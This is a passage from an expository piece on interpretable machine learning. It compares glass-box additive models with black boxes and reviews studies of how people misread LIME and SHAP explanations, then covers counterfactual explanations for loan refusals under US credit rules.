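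Patient 3 shows another limit of such lists. Her predicted risk was 8.73%, just below the base rate, but her six listed terms all raise it, by about 0.20 in total. Other terms must have lowered it by slightly more. Caruana and colleagues explain that she had cancers that respond well to early treatment and had rarely needed to stay in hospital, but the list included only terms that raised her risk, so it did not show how much these facts lowered it.

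These omissions differ from the errors of a post hoc explanation because every number on the list is a term the model adds. Readers can scroll down to see the missing two thirds. Caruana and colleagues estimate that fewer than 100 terms usually matter for one patient, which is still a lot for a doctor to read during a ward round.

### Should high-stakes decisions be limited to glass boxes?

Rudin argues that high-stakes decisions should rely on models people can read, wherever possible. By 2018 she had worked on models for healthcare, criminal justice, energy and credit without finding a high-stakes problem that needed a black box. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* adds that the field developed around tasks such as recognising handwriting and choosing advertisements, where a single mistake does little harm, and that its usual practices are poorly suited to decisions about someone's health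 or freedom.

Part of her case is that complicated models cause practical problems. If a black box with a separate explanation goes wrong, somebody has to debug both. Complicated models also need more data, and people make mistakes when they enter it. If clerks entered the 130 or so factors for the COMPAS re-arrest score and got each one wrong 1% of the time, independently, about 73% of defendants would have at least one error on their form. A defendant could more easily check a rule that used only age and past offences.

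Rudin also gives a reason to expect accurate glass boxes to exist. Very different algorithms often reach nearly the same accuracy on the same data, which suggests that many good models fit the data. She calls these models the Rashomon set, and argues that a large and varied set probably includes at least one simple enough to read. In a 2018 competition run by the credit-scoring company FICO, the organisers told entrants to build a black box that predicted loan defaults and then explain it. Readable models were just as accurate, and an additive model won one of the prizes.

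Rudin considers two possible laws. One would ban black boxes from certain high-stakes uses if a readable model performed equally well. A weaker one would require anyone introducing a black box to report how accurate readable models were on the same task. She accepts that readable models can take more computing and more of an expert's time to build, but thinks a flawed decision is worse. She also accepts that companies earn money from keeping their models secret, and suggests paying them a lump sum for a model that anyone may then use.

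The pneumonia project also produced an argument for putting accuracy first. In their 2005 paper, Cooper and colleagues, including Caruana, concluded that researchers should look for the most accurate model possible, because pneumonia was so common and expensive that even small gains in accuracy were likely to improve care noticeably. If the choice is between a neural network with an AUC of 0.86 and a logistic regression with an AUC of 0.77, rejecting the network also harms patients, because doctors using the weaker model will send home more people who should have stayed. This is a serious objection to choosing logistic regression, but a less serious one to glass boxes in general, because none of the 11 models in that study was an additive model with flexible curves.

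For data in tables, the evidence since then mostly favours Rudin. *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) cites earlier comparisons in which Explainable Boosting Machines were about as accurate as random forests and XGBoost, a popular black box made of boosted trees. Similar average accuracy does not guarantee similar accuracy on every problem, so a hospital would still have to compare the models on its own patients, as Rudin's weaker law would require.

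Her case is harder to make for images. She describes a network that identifies a bird by comparing parts of the photograph, such as the head or throat, with parts of training photographs, then adding up the similarities. Such networks were about as accurate as the ordinary networks they were adapted from. A person can see which pictures the network matched, but it calculates similarity through layers of arithmetic that are as hard to read as any other network's. A person can therefore see more of how it works than with a black box, but still can't follow it from start to finish.

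With text, there is often no readable model to choose. The readmission model could use doctors' notes only after someone had turned them into features. In 2026, the systems that can read a whole note and answer questions about it are large neural networks, and no glass-box model performs nearly as well. The Rashomon argument offers little help here because it depends on many different kinds of model doing about equally well. Rudin's stricter law would not affect these systems, since it applies only where an equally accurate readable model exists. Hospitals would still have to decide whether to use them for high-stakes work at all.

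A ban would also need a test of what counts as readable, and Rudin says no single definition fits every field. The re-arrest rules in her paper would pass any reasonable test, but it is much less clear whether a regulator should accept an additive model with 4,456 terms.

Additive models can also mislead for reasons unrelated to their size. Shree Charran R (2023), in *Cross Feature Selection to Eliminate Spurious Interactions and Single Feature Dominance*, warns that Explainable Boosting Machines may pick up false interactions between redundant features, or let one feature dominate all the feature pairs. Caruana and colleagues point out that adding or removing a correlated feature and retraining the model would change the curves. A curve can therefore show exactly what the model does and still give a doctor the wrong idea about the disease.

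### Do readable models help people make decisions?

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested this in four experiments with 3,800 people recruited online. Participants estimated the prices of apartments on New York's Upper West Side using a linear model. Some saw a model that used two features, the number of bathrooms and the floor area, and others saw one that used eight. Within each group, half saw the model's weights and half saw only its predictions. Everyone saw the same predictions for almost all the apartments, so any difference in how people behaved had to come from how the researchers presented the model.

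In the first experiment, 252 people estimated the prices without a model. The other 998 guessed what the model would predict for each apartment, saw its actual prediction, and then gave their own estimate. People who could see the weights of the two-feature model guessed its predictions best, while those who could see all eight weights did worst, even compared with people who saw no weights.

Participants who saw the simple, readable model could predict what it would do, but they followed its predictions no more closely than participants who saw the eight-feature black box followed theirs. Both groups would have done better on ordinary apartments by copying the model's answers, though they still did better than the group that had no model.

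The researchers also tested whether people would notice a bad prediction. Both models added $350,000 for each bathroom, so they priced an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms far too high. People who could see the weights stayed closer to the inflated price than people who could not, although seeing the weights might have been expected to help them notice the error. A second experiment, with prices a tenth as high in case New York's had confused people, gave the same result.

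In the third experiment, participants priced all the apartments before they saw the model, then could revise their answers. The researchers measured how far each person moved towards the model's prediction. Someone who first said $800,000, saw a prediction of $1.2 million and settled on $1 million had moved halfway. People moved about as far for the two-feature readable model as for the eight-feature black box, and describing the black box as a human expert made no difference. This time, seeing the weights did not make people worse at catching the mistake. They may have noticed the odd number of bathrooms while making their own estimates, before the weights could distract them.

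The fourth experiment tested whether distraction was the cause. Half of the 800 participants saw a warning that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Without the warning, people who could see the weights again did worse than those who couldn't. With the warning, the difference nearly disappeared, and people in both groups moved further from the model's bad prediction.

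These results come from members of the public using one simple model for a task with nothing at stake. Doctors might notice an unusual patient more easily than a layperson notices an unusual apartment, or they might be too busy to look at the weights. Still, the experiments show that designers can't assume a readable model will help people catch its errors. They also suggest two easy remedies: warning users about unusual cases, and having them make their own estimate before they see the model's.

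The weights were very useful to the researchers, who could design the trap because they had read the model beforehand and seen how much it added to the price for an extra bathroom. The Pittsburgh team found the asthma rule in a similar way, by studying a model before any patient depended on it. The participants, by contrast, had to check the weights while also pricing an apartment.

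## Data scientists: checking a model with SHAP and additive models

Data scientists hope to find faults in their predictive models before release, as the Pittsburgh team did with its asthma rule. Accuracy tests often miss these faults because an error in the data usually affects the test cases as well as the training cases. Data scientists therefore also look at what the model has learned or, if it is a black box, at explanations of its outputs.

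LIME and SHAP are especially popular methods for explaining a model's outputs. *How do ML practitioners perceive explainability?*, an interview study of 14 practitioners at 11 companies, found that the practitioners often used both to understand how their models worked. The main alternative is an additive model, which needs no separate explanation. When researchers watched data scientists use SHAP and additive models on data with known faults, the data scientists missed most of the faults.

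### LIME: a simple model near one case

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which can explain any model without looking inside it. Even if no simple formula matches the whole model, one may match it well enough near a single case. To explain why a filter classified an email as spam, LIME does the following:

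1. It makes thousands of altered copies of the email by deleting words at random.
2. It runs every copy through the filter and records the predicted probability of spam.
3. It weights the copies by closeness to the original, so those that lost only a few words count most.
4. It fits a linear model to the filter's outputs, using only a few words, perhaps ten. The weight of each word in this linear model is the word's attribution.

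In symbols, LIME looks for the simple model *g* that minimises

Σ π(*z*) × (*f*(*z*) − *g*(*z*))² + Ω(*g*)

Here *z* is an altered copy, *f* is the black box, π(*z*) measures how close the copy is to the original, and Ω(*g*) is a penalty that grows with the complexity of *g*.

Ribeiro and his co-authors tested LIME on interpretable models that used at most ten features for any one case. On average, LIME found more than 90% of the features these models used. It does less well if the model is highly nonlinear even near the case, or if the parts of the explanation can't represent what the model uses. For example, a list of image patches can't explain a model that labels every sepia-toned photograph "retro".

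LIME makes its copies at random, which is one reason its results can vary from run to run. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warns users not to overlook the uncertainty in fitting LIME's explanations.

### SHAP: sharing out the credit

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, noticed that LIME and five other methods had the same form. Each method gave every feature a number, and the numbers added up, at least roughly, to the model's output. Lundberg and Lee then set three conditions for these numbers:

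- They add up exactly to the output.
- A feature that is missing from the input gets zero.
- If the model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before, whatever the other features are, its number does not fall.

Lundberg and Lee proved that only the Shapley values meet all three conditions. These values come from cooperative game theory, the mathematics of how a group can share what its members earn together. Lundberg and Lee called their method SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations).

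To find the Shapley values, add the features one at a time and note how much each changes the output when it arrives. Then average these changes over every possible order. A model with two features, A and B, might give these outputs:

| Features the model knows | Output |
|---|---|
| Neither | 10 |
| A only | 30 |
| B only | 20 |
| Both | 60 |

Adding A first raises the output from 10 to 30, a change of 20. Adding it after B raises the output from 20 to 60, a change of 40. A's Shapley value is the average of these changes, 30. B adds 10 if it comes first and 30 if it comes second, so its value is 20. The two values sum to 50, which is the whole rise from 10 to 60.

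Removing A from the full input lowers the output by 40, from 60 to 20, although a data scientist who reads "A: 30" might expect it to fall by only 30. Alone, A adds 20 and B adds 10, but together they add 50. The Shapley values split the extra 20 evenly between the two features, but removing either feature eliminates all of it.

An attribution is therefore a feature's share of the prediction, not the effect of changing that feature. To find that effect, a data scientist has to change the input and run the model again. The difference matters even more when a lender gives attributions as its reasons for refusing credit, because the applicant may act on them.

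For any number of features, the Shapley value of feature *i* is

φᵢ = Σ [ |*S*|! (|*F*| − |*S*| − 1)! / |*F*|! ] × [ *f*(*S* with *i*) − *f*(*S*) ]

*F* is the set of all features, and the sum covers every set *S* that leaves out *i*, including the empty set. *f*(*S*) is the model's output given only the features in *S*. The fraction is the proportion of orderings of the features in which exactly those in *S* come before *i*. With two features, the fraction is always one half.

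The number of sets doubles with each extra feature. Seven features have 128 sets, and 20 have more than a million. SHAP software therefore usually samples the sets or uses shortcuts for particular types of model. Kernel SHAP, a version that works with any model, fits a linear model to altered inputs as LIME does, but weights the inputs so that the result approximates the Shapley values.

### What it means to remove a feature

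Most models can't run with a feature missing, so SHAP has to simulate its absence. In principle, *f*(*S*) is the model's average output over cases that share the known values. Since this is hard to calculate, the software often treats the features as independent and fills the gaps with values from other cases in the data.

This causes trouble when features are correlated. Suppose a model predicts home prices from floor area and number of rooms. To remove the floor area of a nine-room house, the software might substitute the area of a studio flat. The training data contains no nine-room home that small, so the model's price for one may be meaningless, but the software still includes that price in the average.

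Averaging only over real nine-room homes would avoid the impossible house, but it can give credit to a feature the model doesn't use. Suppose the model uses only floor area, and prices this house at $500,000 and the average home at $300,000. If the number of rooms always rises in step with floor area, knowing that the house has nine rooms is enough to predict the $500,000 price. Whichever feature is added first gets the whole $200,000 difference, so averaged over both orders, each gets $100,000. Under the independence assumption, floor area gets all $200,000 and the number of rooms gets nothing.

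The version that assumes independence comes closer to showing what the model uses, while the other comes closer to showing what information about the house would help someone predict the output. The same distinction applies to ProPublica's analysis of COMPAS, because race can help predict the scores even if the formula never uses it. Lundberg and Lee's proof is no basis for choosing between the versions, because the values are unique only once someone has chosen how to represent an absent feature.

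### Rankings for the whole model

SHAP explains one output at a time, but data scientists often want a global explanation. The usual software produces one by averaging each feature's absolute SHAP values over all the training cases and ranking the features by these averages. In *Summarize with Caution*, Okeson, Caruana and colleagues (2021) interviewed ten experienced users of such tools, and all ten used these rankings in their work.

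The average doesn't show how a feature's effect is spread across outputs. A feature that moves one output in ten by 10 points gets the same average as one that moves every output by 1 point. The ranking also doesn't show whether a feature raises or lowers the output, because the software drops the signs.

Okeson and her team found that a feature's rank depended on how its influence was measured in a model that used 1994 US census data to predict who earned at least $50,000 a year. Capital gains ranked third by average, at 0.73, well above weekly working hours at 0.43. But capital gains were among the three biggest influences for only 20% of people, compared with 34% for working hours. Capital losses ranked eighth by average but second by the gap between their highest and lowest SHAP values, because a few people had unusually large losses.

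### Faults planted in census data

In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues tested how well data scientists could use these tools to find faults. They first interviewed six data scientists at a large technology company about problems in their everyday work. They identified six common problems from the interviews and built them into a task that used the same census data.

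Eleven other people from the company then worked through the task while the researchers watched. Six had an additive model and its plots, and five had SHAP plots for LightGBM, a black-box model made of boosted decision trees. Everyone received a tutorial on their tool and answered ten questions, six of which concerned the problems. The researchers marked generously, giving credit for any sign of confusion or suspicion, or for asking for more tests.

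| Problem | What the researchers did | Participants who noticed |
|---|---|---|
| Badly filled gaps | Changed the age of 10% of the high earners to 38, the average age | 4 of 11 |
| Outdated data | Asked whether a model trained on 1994 data would work today | 10 of 11 |
| Duplicate categories | Split one type of employer into "Federal Employee", "Federal Worker" and "Federal Govt." | 1 of 11 |
| Redundant features | Included education twice, in words and as a number | 3 of 11 |
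| Arbitrary categories | Sorted weekly hours into 0–30, 30–60, 60–90 and over 90 | 3 of 11 |
| Too few cases to learn from | Asked for ways to improve the model, given 20 of its mistakes | 8 of 11 |

On average, participants noticed about two and a half of the six problems. The two that most people noticed didn't depend on spotting anything odd in a plot. The other four were hidden in the data, and the 11 participants noticed them 11 times out of a possible 44.

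The false ages produced a spike in predicted income at 38, which was visible in the plots. One participant said of it, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." Another ran a statistical test on the data, found that it agreed with SHAP about age, and concluded that nothing was wrong. But the two agreed because both were based on the same faulty data. This participant also trusted SHAP because "a publicly available tool... must be doing something right". A third didn't fully understand the SHAP values but assumed that the tool showed them for a reason.

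Participants rated their understanding of the plots at 5.6 out of 7 on average. Two participants used the tool too little rather than too much. One of them lost faith in SHAP after failing to work out how it calculated its values.

The team then surveyed 197 people with experience of machine learning, who saw the plots but could not explore the data themselves. For about half of them, the researchers had rearranged the feature names in the plots so that the least important features appeared to be the most important. These participants had less confidence in the model than the others, but they found the explanations just as reasonable and were just as willing to release the model. Few people in either group mentioned suspicions. About two thirds of all participants rated the model as ready for use.

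Very few participants could explain what the score on each plot's axis meant. Only 5.6% explained it correctly for the plot of one person's prediction, and 1.9% for the plots of single features and of the overall ranking. For each kind of plot, about half the participants didn't understand the score at all, and many of them mistook it for the model's prediction or the person's actual income group. Most of the others gave part of the answer or repeated the axis label.

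When participants had to justify releasing the model, many relied on their experience with similar accuracy figures. Others made up explanations to fit the plots. One person decided that the model was right to predict higher incomes for widowed people because they were more likely to have inherited money. Another came up with a sensible explanation for what the doctored plots showed.

People with additive models read their plots more accurately and with less effort than people with SHAP, and the doctored plots made them more sceptical of the model. This favours additive models, but Nori and two of the other researchers had helped to create the additive-model software. The tools also explained different models, so the explanations may not account for the whole difference, although the models were about equally accurate, at roughly 90%.

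### Do ready-made plots save too much effort?

Kaur, Conrad and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Gone Bad*, suspected that people misused these tools because of bounded rationality, the idea that people with limited time and information settle for an answer that seems good enough instead of weighing every possibility. A ready-made plot might offer such an answer before anyone has looked closely at the data.

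The researchers divided 119 machine-learning practitioners into five groups and asked them five multiple-choice questions about a model of the census data, such as which change to a person's details would raise the predicted income. Two groups had fixed plots from an additive model or SHAP. Two more had interactive tools that let them edit a person's details and see the new prediction. The control group had no ready-made explanations but could write code to produce them, with hints from the researchers.

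| Group | Minutes on the questions | Mental effort (1–7) | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No ready-made explanations | 19.7 | 4.2 | 59% |
| Additive model, fixed plots | 3.9 | 3.3 | 44% |
| SHAP, fixed plots | 4.6 | 3.5 | 42% |
| Additive model, Microsoft's interactive dashboard | 3.3 | 4.5 | 41% |
| SHAP, Google's interactive What-If Tool | 4.6 | 4.7 | 42% |

People with ready-made explanations answered much faster but less accurately. Many chose wrong answers that the researchers had designed to look right to someone who glanced at the plot or relied on common beliefs about income. The researchers had hoped that interactive tools would make people think harder. These tools required more effort than the fixed plots, but the answers were no better, and users complained of clutter and too many controls.

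The control group could still make its own explanations. Its members wrote more code and read more documentation than the other participants, and some produced their own plots. The experiment is therefore better evidence against ready-made explanations than against explanations in general. The control group's advantage was less than one extra correct answer out of five, and it took about 15 minutes more work. A company might reasonably skip that work for a film recommender, but not for a model that predicts deaths from pneumonia.

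### Experts and novices

Experienced data scientists might be less likely to trust a plot too much. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Naqvi, Balaji and colleagues (2026) watched 12 expert and 11 novice data scientists use SHAP on a model that predicted who survived the sinking of the *Titanic*. They classified participants with a test of AI knowledge and checked the classifications in interviews. All 23 were between 21 and 30, so the experts were still fairly early in their careers.

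Afterwards, participants answered ten questions about the model and its explanations. The novices got 80.9% right and the experts 74.2%. Scores varied widely within both groups, so a gap this small could easily be due to chance. The questions also favoured people who had studied the plots closely, as the novices had.

The experts started with the data and formed their own hypotheses. They skimmed the SHAP plots, mainly to check what they already thought, and often preferred to write their own code. The novices moved quickly to the plots, went back to them repeatedly and generally treated them as the truth, which was risky when they misread one. One novice remembered a plot as showing that men were more likely to survive, when women were.

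The experts' caution also had a drawback. Several saw signs of faults in the data or the model, blamed SHAP for them, and took this as a reason to ignore it. Only two realised that SHAP had helped to expose the faults.

Naqvi's team suggests that novices and experts should record their readings of a plot separately and then compare them, so that the experts don't talk the novices out of a useful observation. They also propose prompting novices to return to the raw data and giving experts more detail on how SHAP calculates its values. They have not tested these ideas.

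### When two explanations disagree

Data scientists often compare several explanations of the same output. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) reports interviews with 25 data scientists. Of these, 22 said they almost always compared explanations, and 21 had often found that the explanations disagreed. One interviewee had seen an explanation in which a bankruptcy counted towards refusing a loan and another in which it counted against refusal.

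The data scientists wanted different methods to agree on the most important features, their order, and whether each raised or lowered the output. They didn't expect the methods to give the same numbers. The researchers based six measures on these criteria. The simplest, feature agreement, is the proportion of top features that two explanations share. Two top-five lists with three features in common score 0.6. Stricter measures also require the shared features to have the same rank, the same sign, or both.

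The team compared LIME, Kernel SHAP and four methods based on gradients, which measure how the output responds to tiny changes in the input. On a neural network that predicted COMPAS risk levels from seven features, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in broadly opposite orders for at least some defendants. The methods generally disagreed more on a credit dataset with 20 features, and more still on news articles, where most pairs gave the same rank to fewer than a tenth of the top words.

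On photographs, agreement between the methods varied. LIME and Kernel SHAP, which both scored whole patches of the image, mostly agreed, with a rank correlation of 0.90 (1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation). The correlation between two of the gradient methods, which scored single pixels, was 0.001.

Explanation methods can give different numbers for the same prediction and all be correct. Suppose a linear credit model adds 2 points for every year in a job, and an applicant has worked for 3 years when the average is 5. The gradient is +2, the points for one more year. Another method multiplies the gradient by the input and gives +6, her total points for employment. With independent features, SHAP gives 2 × (3 − 5) = −4, because she has 4 fewer employment points than the average applicant. A data scientist who saw only the signs might think the methods contradicted each other.

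The researchers showed pairs of conflicting explanations to 25 students, researchers and industry practitioners to see how they chose between them. Participants chose Kernel SHAP in 67% of the disagreements that involved it, but chose the method that multiplies the gradient by the input in only 7% of its disagreements. A third of the reasons they gave concerned the method's theory, stability or publication date, with some people preferring newer methods. In another third, participants said that one explanation fitted their intuition better.

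Fourteen participants had seen such disagreements in their own work. Seven of them relied on personal rules of thumb, such as choosing the method that was easiest to use. Five had no clear way to decide, and only two suggested measuring which explanation was more faithful to the model.

Choosing between explanations by intuition is a particularly bad way to look for faults in a model. If a model relies on something absurd, a faithful explanation will look absurd, and the data scientist may reject it for a more sensible-looking one that hides the fault.

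*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) instead proposes training the model itself so that explanation methods agree more about it. The developer can control how much agreement to aim for. This would make conflicting explanations less common, but two methods can agree and both be wrong about the model.

### Faults that the tools do reveal

Ribeiro and his co-authors had more encouraging results with LIME. They trained a model to tell whether messages came from an online discussion group about Christianity or one about atheism, and it got 94% of the test messages right. LIME showed that the model relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which came from the message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were from the atheism group. On a new set of web pages about the two subjects, the model was right only 57% of the time.

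A second model, trained without many of these misleading words, scored lower on the original test (89%) but higher on the web pages (69%). The researchers showed explanations of both models to people recruited online who weren't experts in machine learning. Most of them correctly picked the second model, although the first had scored higher on the original test.

Other recruits looked at the first model's explanations and marked words that seemed irrelevant, and the researchers retrained the model without those words. After three rounds, which took just under 11 minutes of human work in total, the model did much better on the web pages.

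In another experiment, the researchers deliberately trained a bad model to tell wolves from huskies. Every wolf in its training photographs stood in front of snow and no husky did, so the model learned to recognise snow. Of 27 graduate students who had studied machine learning, 10 trusted the model after seeing ten predictions, including two mistakes, and 12 mentioned snow as a possible clue. After they also saw LIME's explanations, only 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow.

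These faults were probably easier to recognise than the ones in the census data. Anyone can see that "Posting" has nothing to do with atheism, or that snow is not part of a wolf. But age is a sensible predictor of income, so people could easily invent a reason for the spike at 38. LIME and SHAP may therefore be better at exposing a feature that the model shouldn't use than at exposing errors in a relevant feature.

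The evidence that training helps is mixed. In Kaur and colleagues' 2020 survey, people with more machine learning experience read the plots more accurately and were less eager to release the model. In the 2024 experiment, Kaur and colleagues found no sign that experience stopped people from settling for a plausible answer. The novices in the *Titanic* study got better at reading complicated plots during the session, possibly because they had to think aloud, but the study had no comparison group.

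A change to the display had clearer benefits in a small study. Okeson and colleagues first showed seven developers SHAP's usual ranking of features by average importance. They then added three other rankings:

- by the gap between a feature's highest and lowest SHAP values
- by the same gap without the most extreme 5% at each end
- by how often the feature was among the three biggest influences on a prediction

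Five of the seven developers said they would look for places where the rankings disagreed and investigate why. One worked out that a few extreme values had pushed capital gains up the usual ranking. Another, using medical data, found patients with a diastolic blood pressure below 20, which was almost certainly a recording error. The developers also became less sure that they understood the model. The researchers had hoped for this, because the usual ranking had made the developers overconfident.

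Everyone saw the usual ranking first, so some of the improvement may have come from taking a second look. The developers complained mainly about the time it took to compare four rankings. One said that people in industry are often so short of time that they might easily skip the extra rankings.

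## Loan refusals: reasons owed to the applicant

A lender that refuses a loan often gives the applicant a short list of reasons, such as "length of employment". If a model made the decision, the list is a kind of feature attribution. Unlike a data scientist with SHAP plots, the applicant cannot examine the model or run it with different inputs.

An applicant who is refused a loan may want to know why the lender refused her, whether the decision was correct, and what she could change to get a loan. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposes much the same aims for explanations, which are to help people understand a decision, contest it, or get a different result next time.

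The lender wants a reason it can defend to a customer, an auditor or a court, and some lenders edit their models by hand so that the reasons make sense. A regulator wants to know whether the lender treats all its customers lawfully, which is hard to tell from the reasons for single decisions. Wachter and her co-authors expect large-scale statistical analysis to be better than such reasons for finding systematic bias.

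### One refusal, two lists of reasons

Suppose a lender uses this formula and approves anyone who scores zero or more:

score = −3 + 0.05 × income − 0.04 × debt ratio + 0.5 × years in job

Income is measured in thousands of dollars a year, and the debt ratio is the percentage of income spent on debt payments. An applicant earns $40,000, spends 30% of it on debt payments and has been in her job for one year. Her score is −3 + 2 − 1.2 + 0.5 = −1.7, so the lender refuses her.

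Anyone can read this formula, but it does not determine the main reason for the refusal. The applicant's income and time in her job both added points. They count against her only when she is compared with someone else, and the lender has to choose who that is.

One choice is the average applicant, who earns $60,000, has a debt ratio of 20% and has spent five years in the job. Another is someone who only just qualified, with an income of $70,000, a debt ratio of 25% and one year in the job.

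| Feature | Points behind the average applicant | Points behind someone who just qualified |
|---|---|---|
| Years in job | 2.0 | 0 |
| Income | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| Debt ratio | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Total | 3.4 | 1.7 |

Compared with the average applicant, a refused applicant may be held back mainly by her short time in the job. If she is compared instead with someone who barely qualified, the main reason is her income, and her time in the job is not a problem. Both explanations are correct. SHAP would normally produce the first, since it measures each feature against the average.

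The official commentary on Regulation B, the American rule on reasons for refusing credit, allows either comparison, so two lenders using the same formula could lawfully give the same applicant different main reasons.

Both lists give reasons for the refusal, but neither shows her how to get the loan. She needs 1.7 more points, which she could get by earning $34,000 more. If she also cut her debt ratio to 10%, she would need to earn only $18,000 more. Paying off all her debts would add only 1.2 points, which is not enough by itself. Time in the job tops one of the lists, but all she can do about it is wait another 3.4 years.

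A list of reasons can also fail to reveal a mistake. Suppose she has been in her job for five years, but the lender's records show one. With the right figure she would score 0.3 and get the loan. She may notice the error if the lender names her time in the job as the main reason, but if it names only her income and debts, she has no cause to check the employment record. To find out whether the decision was correct, she needs to see the data the lender used as well as its reasons.

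### Searching for the smallest change

Wachter and colleagues propose giving people counterfactual explanations, which identify the feature values that led to a person's score and give the score the model would have produced if those features had had specific other values and everything else had stayed the same. A lender can explain a black box this way because it does not have to describe how the model works.

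Finding a counterfactual is an optimisation problem, which means searching for the values that make some quantity as small as possible. Instead of adjusting the model's weights, as in training, the algorithm keeps them fixed and adjusts the applicant's features. It looks for an altered applicant *x*′ who minimises

λ × (*f*(*x*′) − *y*′)² + *d*(*x*, *x*′)

Here *x* is the real applicant, *x*′ is the altered applicant, *f* is the model and *y*′ is the output she wants. The first part is large if the model's output for *x*′ is far from *y*′. The second part, *d*, is the distance between *x*′ and *x*. A larger λ gives more weight to reaching *y*′. The algorithm starts from random values, finds the best *x*′ it can, and then raises λ and searches again until the output is close enough to *y*′.

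To measure the distance, the algorithm has to add up changes in dollars, percentages and years. Wachter and colleagues suggest dividing each change by the feature's median absolute deviation (MAD). To calculate the MAD for income, find the median income, work out how far each person's income is from it, and take the median of those differences. The distance is then

*d*(*x*, *x*′) = Σ |*x*ₖ − *x*′ₖ| / MADₖ

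where the sum covers every feature *k*. A change counts as small if people in the data differ widely on that feature. This measure also tends to favour changing one or two features over changing all of them slightly, so the explanations are short.

For the loan formula, suppose that the MAD is $15,000 for income, 8 percentage points for the debt ratio and 2 years for time in the job. The three ways to qualify then have these distances:

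| Change | Distance |
|---|---|
| 3.4 more years in the job | 1.7 |
| $34,000 more income | 2.3 |
| $18,000 more income and a debt ratio of 10% | 3.7 |

The "closest" counterfactual is to wait 3.4 years, which doesn't help someone who needs the money now. The measure of closeness is based on how much people differ from each other and doesn't account for how hard it is for one person to change.

An unsuitable distance measure can also produce nonsense. Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grades and score on the LSAT, the entrance exam. They then searched for changes that would have given each of five students an average predicted grade. Race was coded as 0 for white and 1 for black, but with a simple unscaled distance the search returned values such as 0.3 and −0.4. When they allowed only 0 or 1 for race,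 it returned a grade-point average of −1.6 for one student.

Dividing by the MAD while still allowing only 0 or 1 for race gave sensible figures. A white student with an LSAT score of 18.3 would have needed 34.9. A black student with a score of 28 would have needed to score 33.5 and to be white.

Nobody can follow that advice, but it is evidence that the network's predictions depended on race. The same network's explanations for the white students never changed their race, so a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged is not evidence that a model ignores race. A lender therefore cannot use a few such explanations to prove that its own model ignores race.

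### Can the applicant follow the advice?

Researchers use the word recourse for a person's ability to reverse a model's decision through her own actions. A counterfactual gives her recourse only if she can make the change it describes. She cannot change her race, become younger, or gain years in a job any faster. A developer can set the search for counterfactuals to keep such features fixed, or to change them only in the possible direction.

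Features that affect each other are harder to deal with. The advice to earn $34,000 more is right only if nothing else changes. If the applicant gets the money by moving to a new employer, her time in the job drops to zero and she loses half a point. She would then need $44,000 more, assuming her debt ratio stays the same. If her present employer gives her a raise and her debt payments stay the same, her debt ratio falls, and about $25,000 more is enough.

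Wachter and colleagues deliberately treat the features as independent. They argue that a model of how the features affect each other would be very hard to build and to explain to the public. They add that people can use counterfactuals to look for errors in their data, and that it is reasonable to treat such errors as independent. This defence is good when an applicant wants to check her records, because a typing error in her income does not change her recorded time in the job. It is weaker when she wants advice, because a real change in her income may affect her other features. The researchers do suggest calculating changes in income and career together to keep an explanation realistic.

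Most refusals have many possible counterfactuals, so someone has to choose which to show. Wachter and colleagues recommend giving several, chosen to suit the person's abilities and circumstances. A search can find different ones by starting from different random values. But the lender rarely knows whether an applicant could more easily pay off a credit card or find extra work. The applicant could choose better if the lender let her enter the changes she can manage and see whether they would be enough. This would also answer the "what if" questions that few of IBM's products had supported.

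### When the lender retrains the model

A counterfactual describes the model that made the decision, but the lender may be using a different model by the time the applicant returns. Suppose she spends a year following the advice to earn $18,000 more and cut her debt ratio to 10%. Meanwhile, the lender retrains its model on newer data, and the weight on income falls from 0.05 to 0.04.

She now earns $58,000 and has been in her job for two years. Her score under the old formula would be 0.5 points, enough for a loan, but the new one gives −3 + 2.32 − 0.4 + 1 = −0.08, so the lender refuses her again.

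An applicant who follows a lender's advice may still be refused if the model has changed in the meantime. This is more likely when the advice describes the smallest change that would get her approved, because she would then barely qualify. The lender could add a safety margin, but some applicants would then work longer than necessary or give up. It could promise to honour its advice for a year, but it would then have to lend to some people who are bad risks under the new model. Wachter and colleagues describe advice based on the current model, which a person might use to get a better result, but they offer no guarantee. At the very least, a lender could date its advice and warn that the model may change.

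The advice may make the model less accurate. If many people stay in their jobs only to qualify for loans, time in a job may stop being a good sign of a reliable borrower. The next model would then give it less weight, so having waited would help those applicants less.

### What American lenders have to tell applicants

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act prohibits discrimination in lending and entitles people to reasons when a lender turns them down. Under the detailed rules in Regulation B, the lender must either give specific reasons in its notice of refusal (an "adverse action notice") or tell the applicant that she may ask for them. The lender must include the main reasons, and cannot say only that she failed to reach the required score or meet its internal standards.

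The official commentary advises against giving more than about four reasons. Lenders must give the actual reasons, even if an applicant may not see how those reasons relate to repaying a loan, but they don't have to explain how or why a factor counted against her. A lender can therefore comply with American law by citing "length of employment" without saying how long would have been enough, so the applicant is entitled to know why she was refused but not what she would have to change.

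The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency responsible for Regulation B, published two circulars on how these rules apply to complex models. Circular 2022-03 stated that a lender could not use a model so complex that the lender could not give accurate, specific reasons for its decisions. Circular 2023-03 warned lenders not to choose the closest reason on the sample list if it did not match the real one. For example, a lender that cut someone's credit because of where she shopped would probably have to say more than "purchasing history".

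Neither circular still applies. The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists both as withdrawn on 12 May 2025. America's Credit Unions' *Withdrawn! Sixty-Seven Pieces of Guidance Withdrawn by the CFPB* quotes the bureau's statement that the withdrawal is "not necessarily final" but that the bureau should not enforce or rely on the documents in the meantime.

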